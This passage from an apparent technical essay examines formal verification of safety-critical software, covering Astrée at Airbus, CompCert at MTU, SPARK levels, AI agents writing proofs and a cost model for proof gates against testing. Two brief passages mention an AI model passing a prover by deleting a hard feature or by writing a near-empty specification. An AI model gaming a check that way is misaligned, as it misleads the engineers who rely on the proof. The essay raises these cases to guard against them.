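Under these conditions, formal analysis can replace many reviews and some tests. Developers normally measure how much of the code their tests ran, but a proof doesn't run the code. Under DO-333, developers who replace tests with proofs must instead show that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code has no unintended data flows and no parts without a purpose. If the proof is about source code, they must also show that it still holds for the compiled program.

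Even with this credit, a good deal of work remains:

- Traceability. Every requirement must lead to the code that implements it, and all code must lead back to a requirement. A checker can confirm that code satisfies an annotation without knowing which requirement the annotation came from.
- Tests on the target hardware. These must still show that the compiled program meets its high-level requirements on the computer that will run it.
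- Other properties. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, point out that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. They treat running time, memory use and the precision of floating-point results as separate objectives.
- Validation of the requirements, since a proof covers only its own model and specification, as Tolmach and Klaus stress.

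DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A software. A proof that a program has no run-time errors mainly supports one of them, the accuracy and consistency of the source code. That objective also covers matters such as timing and stack use.

### From 467 alarms to none at Airbus

Astrée, an analyser from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, uses abstract interpretation to look for run-time errors in C programs. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* reports that Astrée's designers started from an analyser that gave 1,200 false alarms on a control program of 132,000 lines. Their refinements cut these to 11, or 3 on some versions of the program. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* also gives a length of 132,000 lines for the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, which Astrée proved free of run-time errors in November 2003. The analysis took an hour and 20 minutes.

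Delmas and Souyris, two Airbus engineers, describe the work from the user's side in *Astrée*. Their program, mostly written by a code generator, had about 200,000 lines of C after preprocessing and more than 10,000 global variables. Although Astrée's designers had built it for this kind of program, the first run gave 467 alarms, about one for every 430 lines.

Airbus had to investigate every alarm, because an unexplained alarm can hide other errors. After Astrée reports a possible error, it continues the analysis as if the error didn't happen. For example, if a program writes to position i of a four-element array and i lies between 0 and 10, Astrée reports the write and then assumes that i is at most 3. In a real run with i = 7, the write could change another variable to 0 and cause a division by zero later, and Astrée would give no warning of that division.

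Many of the 467 warnings came from an operator called SYNC. One variable entered it with a range of about −5,000 to 6,700 and left with a range of −1,000,000 to 1,420,000. After the variable passed through SYNC again, its range was the largest a single-precision number can have, so Astrée warned of overflow there and wherever the program used the result.

The cause was widening. When a variable's bounds keep growing from one pass of a loop to the next, an analyser jumps to much larger bounds so that it can finish. Astrée was jumping too often to analyse SYNC precisely, and the engineers had no setting to change this. The Astrée team added one, which halved the frequency of the jumps and brought the total down to 327.

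Most of the remaining alarms involved a function that interpolates between values in a table. With the other details removed, it divides by this difference:

```
table[r + 1] - table[r]
```

In the example the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, so the divisor is never 0. Astrée had only a range for r and combined the values of many entries, much as the eBPF verifier lost the connection between the two parts of the 800-byte buffer. The engineers added two directives that make Astrée analyse each value of r separately. This removed the alarms in the function and many others that depended on its results, leaving 11.

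Some of those 11 alarms were real. One piece of code checks that two hardware inputs are each at least 25 and then divides by their sum. But the program reads the inputs again for the division, and they may have changed to 0 since the check. A test that keeps the inputs constant would never reveal this. Another alarm concerned a constant too large for its type. Most compilers handle this as the programmer intended, but the C standard doesn't guarantee that they will.

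A user without expert knowledge of the analyser eventually brought the number of alarms to zero. Delmas and Souyris say that no alarms remained, while the other Airbus paper says that no false alarms did. The difference matters because removing the true alarms required changing the program, not the analyser's settings.

Each full analysis took six hours. To avoid waiting that long after every change, the engineers copied the code that triggered an alarm into a small program, found a fix there and then applied it to the full program.

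### The style of the generated code

The code generator produced the Airbus program in a form that suited Astrée. Souyris and Delmas describe a fixed schedule in which no task interrupts another. Loops are short and stay inside small library components, except for the main loop, which runs once per clock tick. The engineers gave Astrée a limit of 3.6 million iterations for the main loop, which is ten hours at one tick every 10 milliseconds.

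Other features made the analysis harder. The generator often stores the result of a comparison in a Boolean variable and tests it much later, by which time an ordinary analyser has lost the link between the Boolean and the numbers compared. The programs also contain chains of digital filters, which smooth sensor readings by combining them with earlier results. Intervals describe a filter's output imprecisely, and early versions of Astrée reported many overflows that couldn't happen. Its designers added special abstractions for both the Booleans and the filters.

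The generator kept to a narrow style, and researchers then built a checker around that style instead of asking the generator to satisfy an existing checker. This was a large investment that made sense only because Airbus had a whole family of similar programs. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that Astrée had reached zero false alarms on Airbus control programs of up to a million lines. The analyser excludes recursion and dynamic memory allocation, but embedded programs rarely use either.

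Results were weaker outside this family. One Airbus program rearranges data between systems according to large constant tables. Astrée gave few false alarms on it, but the engineers could not remove one of them by tuning. It disappeared only after Astrée's developers changed how two of the tool's abstractions share information.

A much harder case was 1.6 million lines of Airbus software whose tasks run under a real-time operating system and can interleave. After four years of work on a version called AstréeA, the analyser could process all of it, "albeit with many alarms", according to *INS*, a project description from the French research funding agency ANR.

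*Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry* (2023) describes running Astrée on driver-assistance, braking and cruise-control software. A tool inferred contracts, which state what each function may assume and must guarantee. With these contracts, the alarms for driver assistance fell from 49 to 26, not counting those caused by compiler-specific functions and intentional endless loops. Some false alarms remained because the code relied on neighbouring elements being different, which the contracts could not express.

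Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise again, in which case the supplier has to adapt the tool. They conclude that supplier and customer need a close relationship, in which the customer reveals how its programs are built and provides examples. An AI generator whose style changes with every new model would be difficult for such a supplier to support, but it could be told to write in the style that the analyser already handles.

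### SCADE and the qualified generator

The opposite choice is to trust the generator instead of checking its output. Engineers use SCADE to draw control software as diagrams with a precise meaning, and its code generator, KCG, turns the diagrams into C. The vendor supplies evidence for qualifying KCG at TQL-1. A developer who uses this evidence can verify the diagram and needn't compare it with the generated C.

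This avoids false rejections, since no checker has to approve the generated code. But the vendor has to develop the generator almost as carefully as flight software and update the evidence whenever the generator changes. KCG also accepts only models written in its own restricted language. The approach works for a translator with fixed rules but offers little to an AI model that can write a different program each time for the same request.

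Qualifying the generator doesn't make the analyser unnecessary either, because a faithful generator will turn a diagram that can overflow into C that can overflow. This is one reason for an aircraft maker to run Astrée on code from a trusted generator.

Framatome, which makes control systems for nuclear power plants, checks its generator's output every time. Its engineers connect ready-made function blocks in a diagram, and a generator turns the diagram into C. Kreckel and Bérard (2026), in *Certified Translation in TXS Core*, describe a separate program that compares the two:

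- the C code and the diagram must contain the same blocks;
- they must contain the same signals between blocks;
- the code must run the source of each signal before its destination.

This is a very simple form of translation validation. The checks are easy because the generator only arranges calls to existing blocks and copies data between them. They would also reject some correct code, for example if a future generator left out a block whose result is unused. Framatome wrote the verifier separately from the generator and in a different programming language, so that the same mistake is less likely to occur in both.

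CompCert then compiles the C code. It handled long lists of small copies badly, producing machine code about twice as large and slow as GCC's. Kreckel and Bérard describe a new optimisation, proved correct in Rocq, that merges neighbouring copies. On code for a reactor protection system, the optimisation made the copying sections 1.9 times smaller and faster, about level with GCC. It also replaced an unproved part of CompCert with a simpler, proved one. But they say the toolchain can't replace thorough validation of the finished control system.

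### CompCert for emergency generators

MTU Friedrichshafen makes diesel engines that supply electricity to nuclear plants when the grid fails. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) describe in *CompCert* how MTU moved the engines' control software to the CompCert compiler under IEC 60880, a nuclear software standard. Some of them work for MTU and others for AbsInt, which sells CompCert.

MTU's old compiler had a long record of use but no proof of correctness. New bugs appeared from time to time, and MTU had to work out whether each one affected its code. Once the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU could either pay for continued bug checks or qualify a newer version with a commercial test suite, and both options were expensive.

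The move to CompCert was easy because the software already used a small part of C. MTU's rules are based on MISRA C and restrict programmers mainly to integer arithmetic, without unions, bit fields or enumerated types. The only related change programmers had to make to the source code was to write interrupt handlers and inline assembly in separate assembly files, because CompCert didn't accept the old compiler's marking for interrupt handlers or assembly code inside C functions.

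CompCert's proof covers most of the compiler but not the whole path from source text to running program. MTU filled the gaps with other tools:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing by GCC | A test suite, and rules that allow only simple macros |
| Compilation by CompCert | The machine-checked proof, and a validation suite for parts outside it |
| Assembling and linking by GCC | Valex, a validator that compares the final program with CompCert's output |
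| No undefined behaviour in the C code | Astrée |

MTU also had to qualify Astrée and Valex, and then tested the complete system in a simulator and on a real engine. The proof therefore removed much of the doubt about one step, but more tools needed evidence.

In return, MTU got the lower processor load that AbsInt quotes, and worst-case stack use fell by around 40%. MTU had run its old compiler without optimisation because it wanted output that was easy to trace back to the source and didn't trust the optimiser. Both gains come largely from being able to optimise, so a company that already optimises its code is unlikely to gain as much.

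### What the coding rules forbid

Many companies restrict which language features their programmers can use long before they prove anything about the code. The best-known rules for C are MISRA C, which began in the car industry, and the Power of Ten, which Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published in 2006. SPARK is a restricted form of Ada with a prover, GNATprove.

| Rules | Examples of what they forbid | What happens to an exception |
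|---|---|---|
| MISRA C | Recursion, the standard memory allocator, reading a variable before setting it | Depends on whether the rule is mandatory, required or advisory |
| Power of Ten | Recursion, `goto`, loops without a provable limit, memory allocation after start-up, function pointers | Rewrite the code until the tools give no warnings |
| SPARK | Changing data through one name while another name for it is in use, pointers without a single owner, side effects inside expressions | Exclude the code from SPARK, or justify a single unproved check |

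MISRA C allows no exceptions to its mandatory rules. A developer who breaks a required rule must write a deviation that explains the reason and how they addressed the risk. Advisory rules need less paperwork. The 2012 edition also labels each rule as decidable or undecidable. A tool can always find a `goto`, but it can't always tell whether a variable has a value before the program reads it. At MTU, an automatic checker covered more than 85% of the coding guidelines, and people had to judge the rest, such as whether names were easy to understand.

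Under Holzmann's rules, a programmer whose correct code triggers a false alarm should rewrite it to be more obviously correct. The rules accept this checkability tax on the theory that code that triggers false alarms will often confuse a reader too. The SYNC alarms at Airbus are a counterexample. It made sense to improve the analyser to handle that operator's code, and rewriting the code would have meant changing a component that many diagrams used.

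A `goto` with a good excuse doesn't invalidate any proof, but a wrong justification in SPARK can.

SPARK also lets a team choose how much to prove. AdaCore's *Tools for Space Software Development* describes levels from Bronze to Platinum, each with its own benefits and costs. Below Bronze is Stone, which requires only that the code stay within the SPARK language. The others are:

- Bronze: the program sets variables before reading them, and data flows only where the programmer has said it may;
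- Silver: no run-time errors, such as overflow or an array index out of range;
- Gold: selected important properties, for example that a lock is always released;
- Platinum: everything in the functional specification.

Each part of a program can have its own level, so developers can prove a great deal about a small security component and much less about the code that displays its status.

### SPARK at NVIDIA

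The chip company NVIDIA uses SPARK for some of its critical software, and its published procedure makes passing the prover a formal requirement. Programmers prove each subprogram as they write it. At the end, NVIDIA's *Unit Verification* requires them to delete intermediate files that could contain old results and run GNATprove again on the whole unit. If several projects use a unit, programmers have to run the prover on each project.

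NVIDIA's *Requirements Concerning Tool Switches* lists the prover settings that a project must use and those it must not, with a reason for each. Such precautions matter for any gate, because "proved" in a report means little if an engineer ran the tool on outdated files or switched off one of its checks.

AdaCore, which sells SPARK's tools, presents NVIDIA as a success story. NVIDIA's decision to keep using SPARK is better evidence than a vendor's praise, since a company that large has the money to go back to C. But we can't tell from it how many correct subprograms failed their first proof or how long programmers spent on them.

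### AI agents and the SPARK prover

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK. The software runs without an operating system and includes classical and post-quantum cryptography and TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic. Philipp's motivation was that agents write code faster than people can review it.

AdaCore recommends a similar loop for moving C programs to SPARK. An AI model translates a file, fixes any problems the compiler reports and runs the existing tests. It then revises the code until GNATprove accepts it at the Silver level, and runs the tests again. The tests are repeated because a Silver proof doesn't check that the program does what it should, so a model could get the code accepted by removing a difficult feature.

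Repairing an old proof can be quick. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* describes an agent that needed about an hour and a few general hints to fix proofs in an AdaCore repository. The code already contained detailed specifications and many of the intermediate facts that explained why it was correct. The agent had much less to invent than it would for new code, so this is weak evidence about how much effort a first proof takes.

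AdaCore has since built a product around the idea, GNAT Foundry, which combines AI code generation with SPARK proof and work on requirements. The company's blog post of 26 November 2026, *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, claims that the product "proves every line". The value of this vendor's claim depends on the level of proof. At Silver, it would mean that no line causes a run-time error. At Platinum, it would have the much stronger meaning that the program meets its whole functional specification.

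AdaCore is also preparing for Rust. *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust* (Barker, 2026) reports the company's collaboration with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University on Verus for high-integrity systems. In April, AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) had described an experiment with an AI agent and OpenUxAS, a US Air Force research platform for teams of drones. Its short answer to how well AI writes Ada was "quite well!"

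### The regulators' position on AI-written code

Regulators have paid more attention to AI that runs inside a safety system than to AI that writes the system's code. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's March 2026 route map (ONR, 2026) is about systems that contain AI or machine learning. EASA's November 2025 proposal on trustworthy AI and the FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety are also mainly about AI as part of an aircraft or its operation.

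Developers who use AI to write conventional code therefore have to rely mostly on the general rules, which are fairly permissive. DO-178C sets objectives for the software and doesn't require the programmer to be a person, so an unqualified model may write the code as long as the developer then verifies it in full.

Independence is probably a harder question. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires that someone other than the author, or a tool, do many of the checks. A prover is independent of the model that wrote the code, but if the same model also wrote the specification and the tests, one misunderstanding could appear in all three, and the prover would accept the result. The simplest fix is for a person to write or at least approve the specification, which leaves people with a large part of the work.

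Nuclear regulators are trying to agree on what they expect of software in general. ONR's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* announces a revised common position by ONR and ten other regulators and technical organisations, from countries including Canada, China, Germany and South Korea. Such agreement could make a proof more valuable, because a supplier could use it as evidence in several countries.

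### What practitioners say about the barriers

Surveys suggest that engineers see the benefits of formal methods but find them hard to use. In 2020, Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler published an online survey of 216 professionals, mostly in Europe and North America. Respondents intended to use formal methods more than they had before, but rated them poorly for ease of use. The main difficulties they reported were scaling to large systems and a lack of skills and training.

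Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol surveyed 130 formal methods experts in the same year. The experts most often chose engineers' lack of training as the barrier. They had made their careers in the field, so they may have been quicker to blame engineers' education than the methods.

A 2009 survey by Jim Woodcock and colleagues covered 62 industrial projects. Three times as many teams reported that formal methods had reduced development time as reported an increase. That result is hard to generalise, because teams with a good experience are more likely to answer such a survey.

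All three surveys came before AI agents could write long proofs. If the agents remove most of the need for proof skills, the answers about training may already be out of date. Engineers would still need to write specifications and understand why a checker rejected a program. Souyris and Delmas found that users of Astrée had to know its principles, but thought ordinary software engineers could learn them.

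The case reports have the same bias as the surveys. Airbus, MTU and Framatome all describe tools they went on to use, and the people who built or sold those tools often helped write the papers. Failed adoptions, like abandoned proof projects, are seldom published. AstréeA's difficulties are public partly because a research agency funded the work and a new proposal had to explain what was still missing.

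## A cost model for choosing between proof and testing

A team that has to verify a software component can put it through a checking gate or rely on testing and review. For the gate, the cost depends on seven quantities:

- a, the chance that the checker accepts an attempt at a task that can pass;
- c, the cost of generating and checking one attempt;
- n, the limit on attempts;
- q, the share of tasks that the generator can never get through the gate;
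- H, the cost of handing a task to a person, including any tests that a proof would have replaced;
- S, the cost of writing and reviewing the specification;
- R, the cost of the certification work that remains after a proof.

A task that can pass fails n times in a row with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The generator makes each new attempt only if all earlier ones failed, so the expected number of attempts is 1 + (1 − a) + … + (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)/a. A task that can never pass uses up all n attempts and then goes to a person. The expected cost per component is therefore:

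```
S + R
  + c * [ (1 - q) * (1 - (1 - a)^n) / a  +  q * n ]     (attempts)
  + H * [ q  +  (1 - q) * (1 - a)^n ]                   (handovers)
```

### Retries and handovers

In a made-up example, a = 0.3, c = $5, n = 8 and H = $4,000. If every task can pass, the generator makes 3.1 attempts on average, which cost about $16. It still fails all eight attempts on 5.8% of tasks, and handing those to a person adds an average of about $231 per component. If one task in ten can never pass, attempts cost about $18 per component and handovers about $608, of which $400 comes from the tasks that can never pass.

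The rest comes mostly from giving up too early. After eight failures there is a 66% chance that the task can never pass, but one more $5 attempt still saves $410 on average. With these numbers the team should stop only after 22 attempts, which cuts the combined cost of attempts and handovers from $626 to $427. The combined cost can't fall below q × H, or $400, wherever the team sets the limit.

The formula assumes that every task that can pass is equally easy, which is unrealistic. GPT-5.5 completed 10.5% of 200 proofs when Xie and colleagues gave it one attempt at each, and 20.5% when they gave it ten. If every proof had a 10.5% chance on each attempt, it would have completed 67% in ten attempts. The formula fits both results if a is about 0.5 and q is about 0.8.

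That q depends on the generator as much as on the checker, since GPT-5.5 did much better when it saw the verifier's error messages, and Claude Opus 5.5 later proved the whole benchmark in Lean. A team can estimate its own q by running many attempts on a sample of its tasks and finding where the share of accepted tasks levels off. The team has to repeat the measurement when it changes models.

### The break-even point

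Let V be the cost of verifying the component by testing and review alone. The gate is cheaper when

```
S + attempts + handovers  <  V - R
```

The right-hand side is the cost of the work that a proof replaces. With the numbers above and a limit of eight attempts, attempts and handovers together cost about $246 + $3,794 × q, so each percentage point of q adds $38. The table sets V at $4,000 and varies the other quantities:

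| S | R | q | Cost with the gate | Compared with testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2,000 | 0 | $2,746 | $1,254 less |
| $500 | $2,000 | 0.1 | $3,126 | $874 less |
| $500 | $2,000 | 0.3 | $3,884 | $116 less |
| $1,500 | $2,000 | 0.1 | $4,126 | $126 more |
| $500 | $3,000 | 0.1 | $4,126 | $126 more |
| $1,500 | $1,000 | 0.1 | $3,126 | $874 less |

With S at $500 and R at $2,000, the gate is cheaper when q is below 33%. If the specification costs $1,500 instead, the limit drops to 7%. Halving the price of an attempt saves only $9 per component.

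The comparison also treats the two methods as equally good at stopping errors. If, in every thousand components, a proof would stop one defect that testing misses, and such a defect costs $1 million, the team should add $1,000 to V. That would make the gate cheaper in every row of the table. For safety-critical software this term could easily outweigh all the others, but it is also the term teams have the least data on.

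### What certification testing costs

Published figures for V are mostly multiples and percentages. *Correctness By Construction* (Amey, 2002) repeats a common claim that developing software to Level A of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, costs five times as much as non-critical development. By that rule, the $4,000 in the table is the extra cost of certifying a component that would otherwise cost $1,000. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports, citing a NASA document, that projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development work. Both figures are rules of thumb for expensive projects, not averages.

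Amey attributes much of the extra cost at Level A to a test coverage rule called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition in a logical expression can change the result by itself. Suppose an alarm sounds only if A, B and C are all true. One test makes all three true, and three more each make a different one false. MC/DC therefore needs four tests here instead of all eight combinations, and ten conditions joined by "and" would need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

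The number of tests is modest, but developers still find the rule expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a 1999 industry survey in which 74% of respondents called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. It also cites a case study by Dupuy and Leveson, who found that MC/DC was not significantly more expensive than lower levels of coverage and that the additional tests exposed important errors. If Dupuy and Leveson are right, a proof that removes only the MC/DC requirement saves little, and a proof has to replace the low-level tests themselves to save much.

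Airbus engineers write a formal contract for each C function, and a prover checks the code against it in place of unit tests. Moy and Ledinot report that this "unit proof" takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes maintenance easier, and that Airbus has used it on parts of the A380, A350 and A400M software. R is still large because Airbus also has to run integration tests and do the extra checks that DO-333 requires when a proof replaces tests. One of these checks, the search for unreachable code, is a manual review because DO-333 doesn't accept formal analysis for it.

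The number of releases can decide whether a proof pays. At Dassault-Aviation, control engineers spent about a person-month per release showing by hand that abnormal inputs couldn't break the assumptions in the flight-control software. Setting up an automatic proof of the same thing also took about a person-month, so it saved nothing on a single release. After that it saved about a person-month each time, until a major change to the algorithms required an expert again. In the formula, a team can divide any such one-off cost by the number of releases it expects. (The proof replaced human analysis here, since Dassault had never tested for these failures.)

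AI also makes testing cheaper, which lowers V. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, argues that good code used to be expensive because of the tests, benchmarks and specifications it needed, which an agent can now produce cheaply. Microsoft's *DeepTest* (2026) describes a tool that infers specifications from existing software and writes tests for them. The tool contributed thousands of tests to dozens of projects and found dozens of bugs. A team that compares the cost of machine-written proofs with that of hand-written tests will therefore overestimate what the gate saves. It is less clear how far this applies to certified software, where V also includes independent review and the evidence an authority wants to see.

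### Specifications, handovers and large proofs

*A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) gives a rough idea of what S might be for a small component. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, built a client for distributed locks in about three hours of personal time and a day of an AI agent's time, without reading any of the implementation. At an assumed $150 an hour, the three hours cost $450. But Brooker has written software for 30 years, an older version of the client already existed, and the component didn't need certification.

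People seem to be writing the specifications themselves while handing the proofs to AI. For a small verified data structure, Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, wrote the specifications largely by hand and used AI heavily for the proofs. Letting AI write both would reduce S, but someone would then have to find the wrong specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so about a third of those that compiled were unfaithful. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in machine-written Verus specifications.

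The $4,000 for H would pay for very little critical code. Praxis High Integrity Systems' *Recent Results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK* (2005) challenged buyers to demand high-integrity software for less than $100 a line. $4,000 buys 40 lines at $100 each, or 11 at the $362 a line that seL4's developers reported. For a 200-line component, H would be $20,000 even at the Praxis price, and handovers would cost about $3,000 per component with q at 0.1 and eight attempts. V would presumably be higher too.

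Five dollars an attempt is more than Opus 5.5 needed for short problems, but far too little for proofs about compiled libraries, such as the 123 in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). The first attempt is worth making only if its price, c, is less than a × (1 − q) × H, which is $1,080 in the example with q at 0.1. If it costs more, the team should give the task to a person straight away.

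### When restricting the language pays

A restricted language or coding style can raise the share of tasks that pass, but it adds cost to every component, including those that would have passed anyway. In the example, a restriction that lowers q from 0.1 to 0.02 saves about $304 per component. It is worthwhile if the extra design work and lost speed cost less than that, or about two hours of an engineer's time. If the restriction also makes 5% of all tasks impossible to implement, q falls only to 0.07 and the saving shrinks to $114.

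A new language can also lower a, because AI models have seen few programs in it. Amey makes a similar point about people, using the example of Newspeak, a precise language with no compiler or textbook to buy and no staff to hire. *Truss*, by finiteloop, offers a language designed for software that agents write. Suppose such a language cuts q to 0.02 but lowers a from 0.3 to 0.1. With eight attempts, the cost of attempts and handovers nearly triples, from $626 to $1,796. With 60 attempts, it falls to $142. So when attempts are cheap, a team can accept a much lower a in exchange for a lower q, provided it raises the limit on attempts.

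In the best-known industrial case, the savings came from cheaper testing instead. Lockheed wrote the mission computer software for the C-130J transport aircraft in SPARK, and Amey reports that the testing for Level A certification cost less than a fifth of the industry norm. If $1,000 of R is testing, cutting that to one-fifth saves $800 per component, well over twice what the lower q saved.

Lockheed saved this money mainly by finding errors before testing started. In one case, a function that decided whether to sound a cockpit alarm never set its result for one of the three alert levels, so it returned whatever was in memory. Any non-zero value counted as "sound the alarm", which was the right answer, so a test could run the faulty path and still pass. A week of ordinary testing had failed to explain the fault, and SPARK's analysis found it in 20 minutes.

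SPARK's tools found that error by tracing the flow of data, without a proof that the function met its specification. A restriction like this can therefore benefit a team that never uses proofs, and it lowers V as well as the cost of the gate. Lockheed also used precise requirement tables, prototypes and code templates, so we can't credit the whole saving to SPARK. Amey and Chapman both worked for Praxis, which developed SPARK's tools, though Chapman describes a less successful SPARK project in addition to three large ones.

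Comparisons of the errors left in the aircraft's software need more caution. Amey says that reviewers found no statistically significant difference between Level A and Level B code. This would cast doubt on MC/DC, but a small difference can easily fail to reach significance. In *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), Daniels, who helped to analyse the C-130J software, calls an analysis by the defence company QinetiQ flawed.

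SHOLIS, a British system that tells a ship's crew when a helicopter can safely land, had 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements and 74,000 lines of SPARK annotations, according to *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* by King, Hammond and colleagues. That is about 2.7 lines of annotation per line of Ada, although the developers deliberately spread some of the annotations over many lines. The tools proved about 76% of the 9,000 verification conditions automatically, and people proved nearly all the others with an interactive prover.

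### Mixed gates

A mixed gate proves what it can and tests the rest. A task that fails every attempt then costs F, the cost of testing the generated code, instead of H. Suppose S is $500 and F is the $2,000 of testing that a proof would have replaced. If q is 0.1, attempts and fallback tests cost about $322 per component, compared with $626 when a person takes over.

The mixed gate also stays cheaper than testing everything at a much higher q, up to about 72% in the example, compared with 33% for the pure gate. It is cheaper as long as the specification and the attempts cost less than the tests that accepted proofs replace. The saving depends on the rejected code being good enough to test and keep, and the tested components get only the assurance that tests provide.

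GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) is a prototype of such a gate, developed with Microsoft Research. It works as follows:

1. An AI planning tool reads the code and asks the team what the software should do, for example whether only administrators' accounts may receive administrator tokens.
2. The tool records the answers in a document, along with a boundary around the parts that the team will trust without proof. Two reviewers must approve the plan.
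3. The parts of the document that can be formalised become a Verus specification.
4. Verus checks the proof that the agent's code meets this specification. Tests cover the trusted parts, such as a third-party cryptography library or a user interface.
5. An AI model looks for gaps, which go back to the coding agent. If the specification contradicts itself, the team has to decide what it meant.
6. The finished code comes with a record of which results rest on proof and which on tests.

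These steps use human time on S to reduce line-by-line review. GitHub Next warns that a model left to write its own specification tends to choose one that rules out almost nothing, and calls the result "vibe verification". Human approval is meant to prevent this, but two reviewers can still approve a weak specification.

PDD Kit has no measured costs yet. A diagram on the project's page shows less time spent on review, but its widths are illustrative, according to the caption. Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), an AI-written summary of Microsoft Research's post, reports that the trial covered the login logic of a demonstration shop and found existing bugs. Login logic is small and has clear rules, so even a good result there would be weak evidence about q for a whole application.

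Older projects offer better evidence that proof and testing work well together. SHOLIS used both, and King and colleagues found that proofs about the written specification found more faults for the effort than the most efficient kind of testing. Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, quotes engineer David Mentré's ranking of the project's methods, which puts specification proofs first, then system and integration tests, then proofs about the code, and unit tests last. But *SHOLIS Analysis* notes that testing found most of the bugs. The ranking supports Airbus's practice of replacing unit tests with proofs and keeping the integration tests.

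A mixed gate also has to keep the tested parts from invalidating the proofs. SHOLIS ran critical and less critical code on one processor, and its developers proved partial correctness (that the code gives the right result if it finishes) only for the critical code. They therefore also had to trace information flow through the whole program to show that the other code couldn't interfere with critical data. For all of the code, they had to justify that every loop ends and prove that no run-time error could occur. In PDD Kit's case, a proof that only administrators get administrator tokens may depend on a cryptography library that the team has only tested. If the library accepts a forged signature, the system admits the wrong person even though the proof is still valid.
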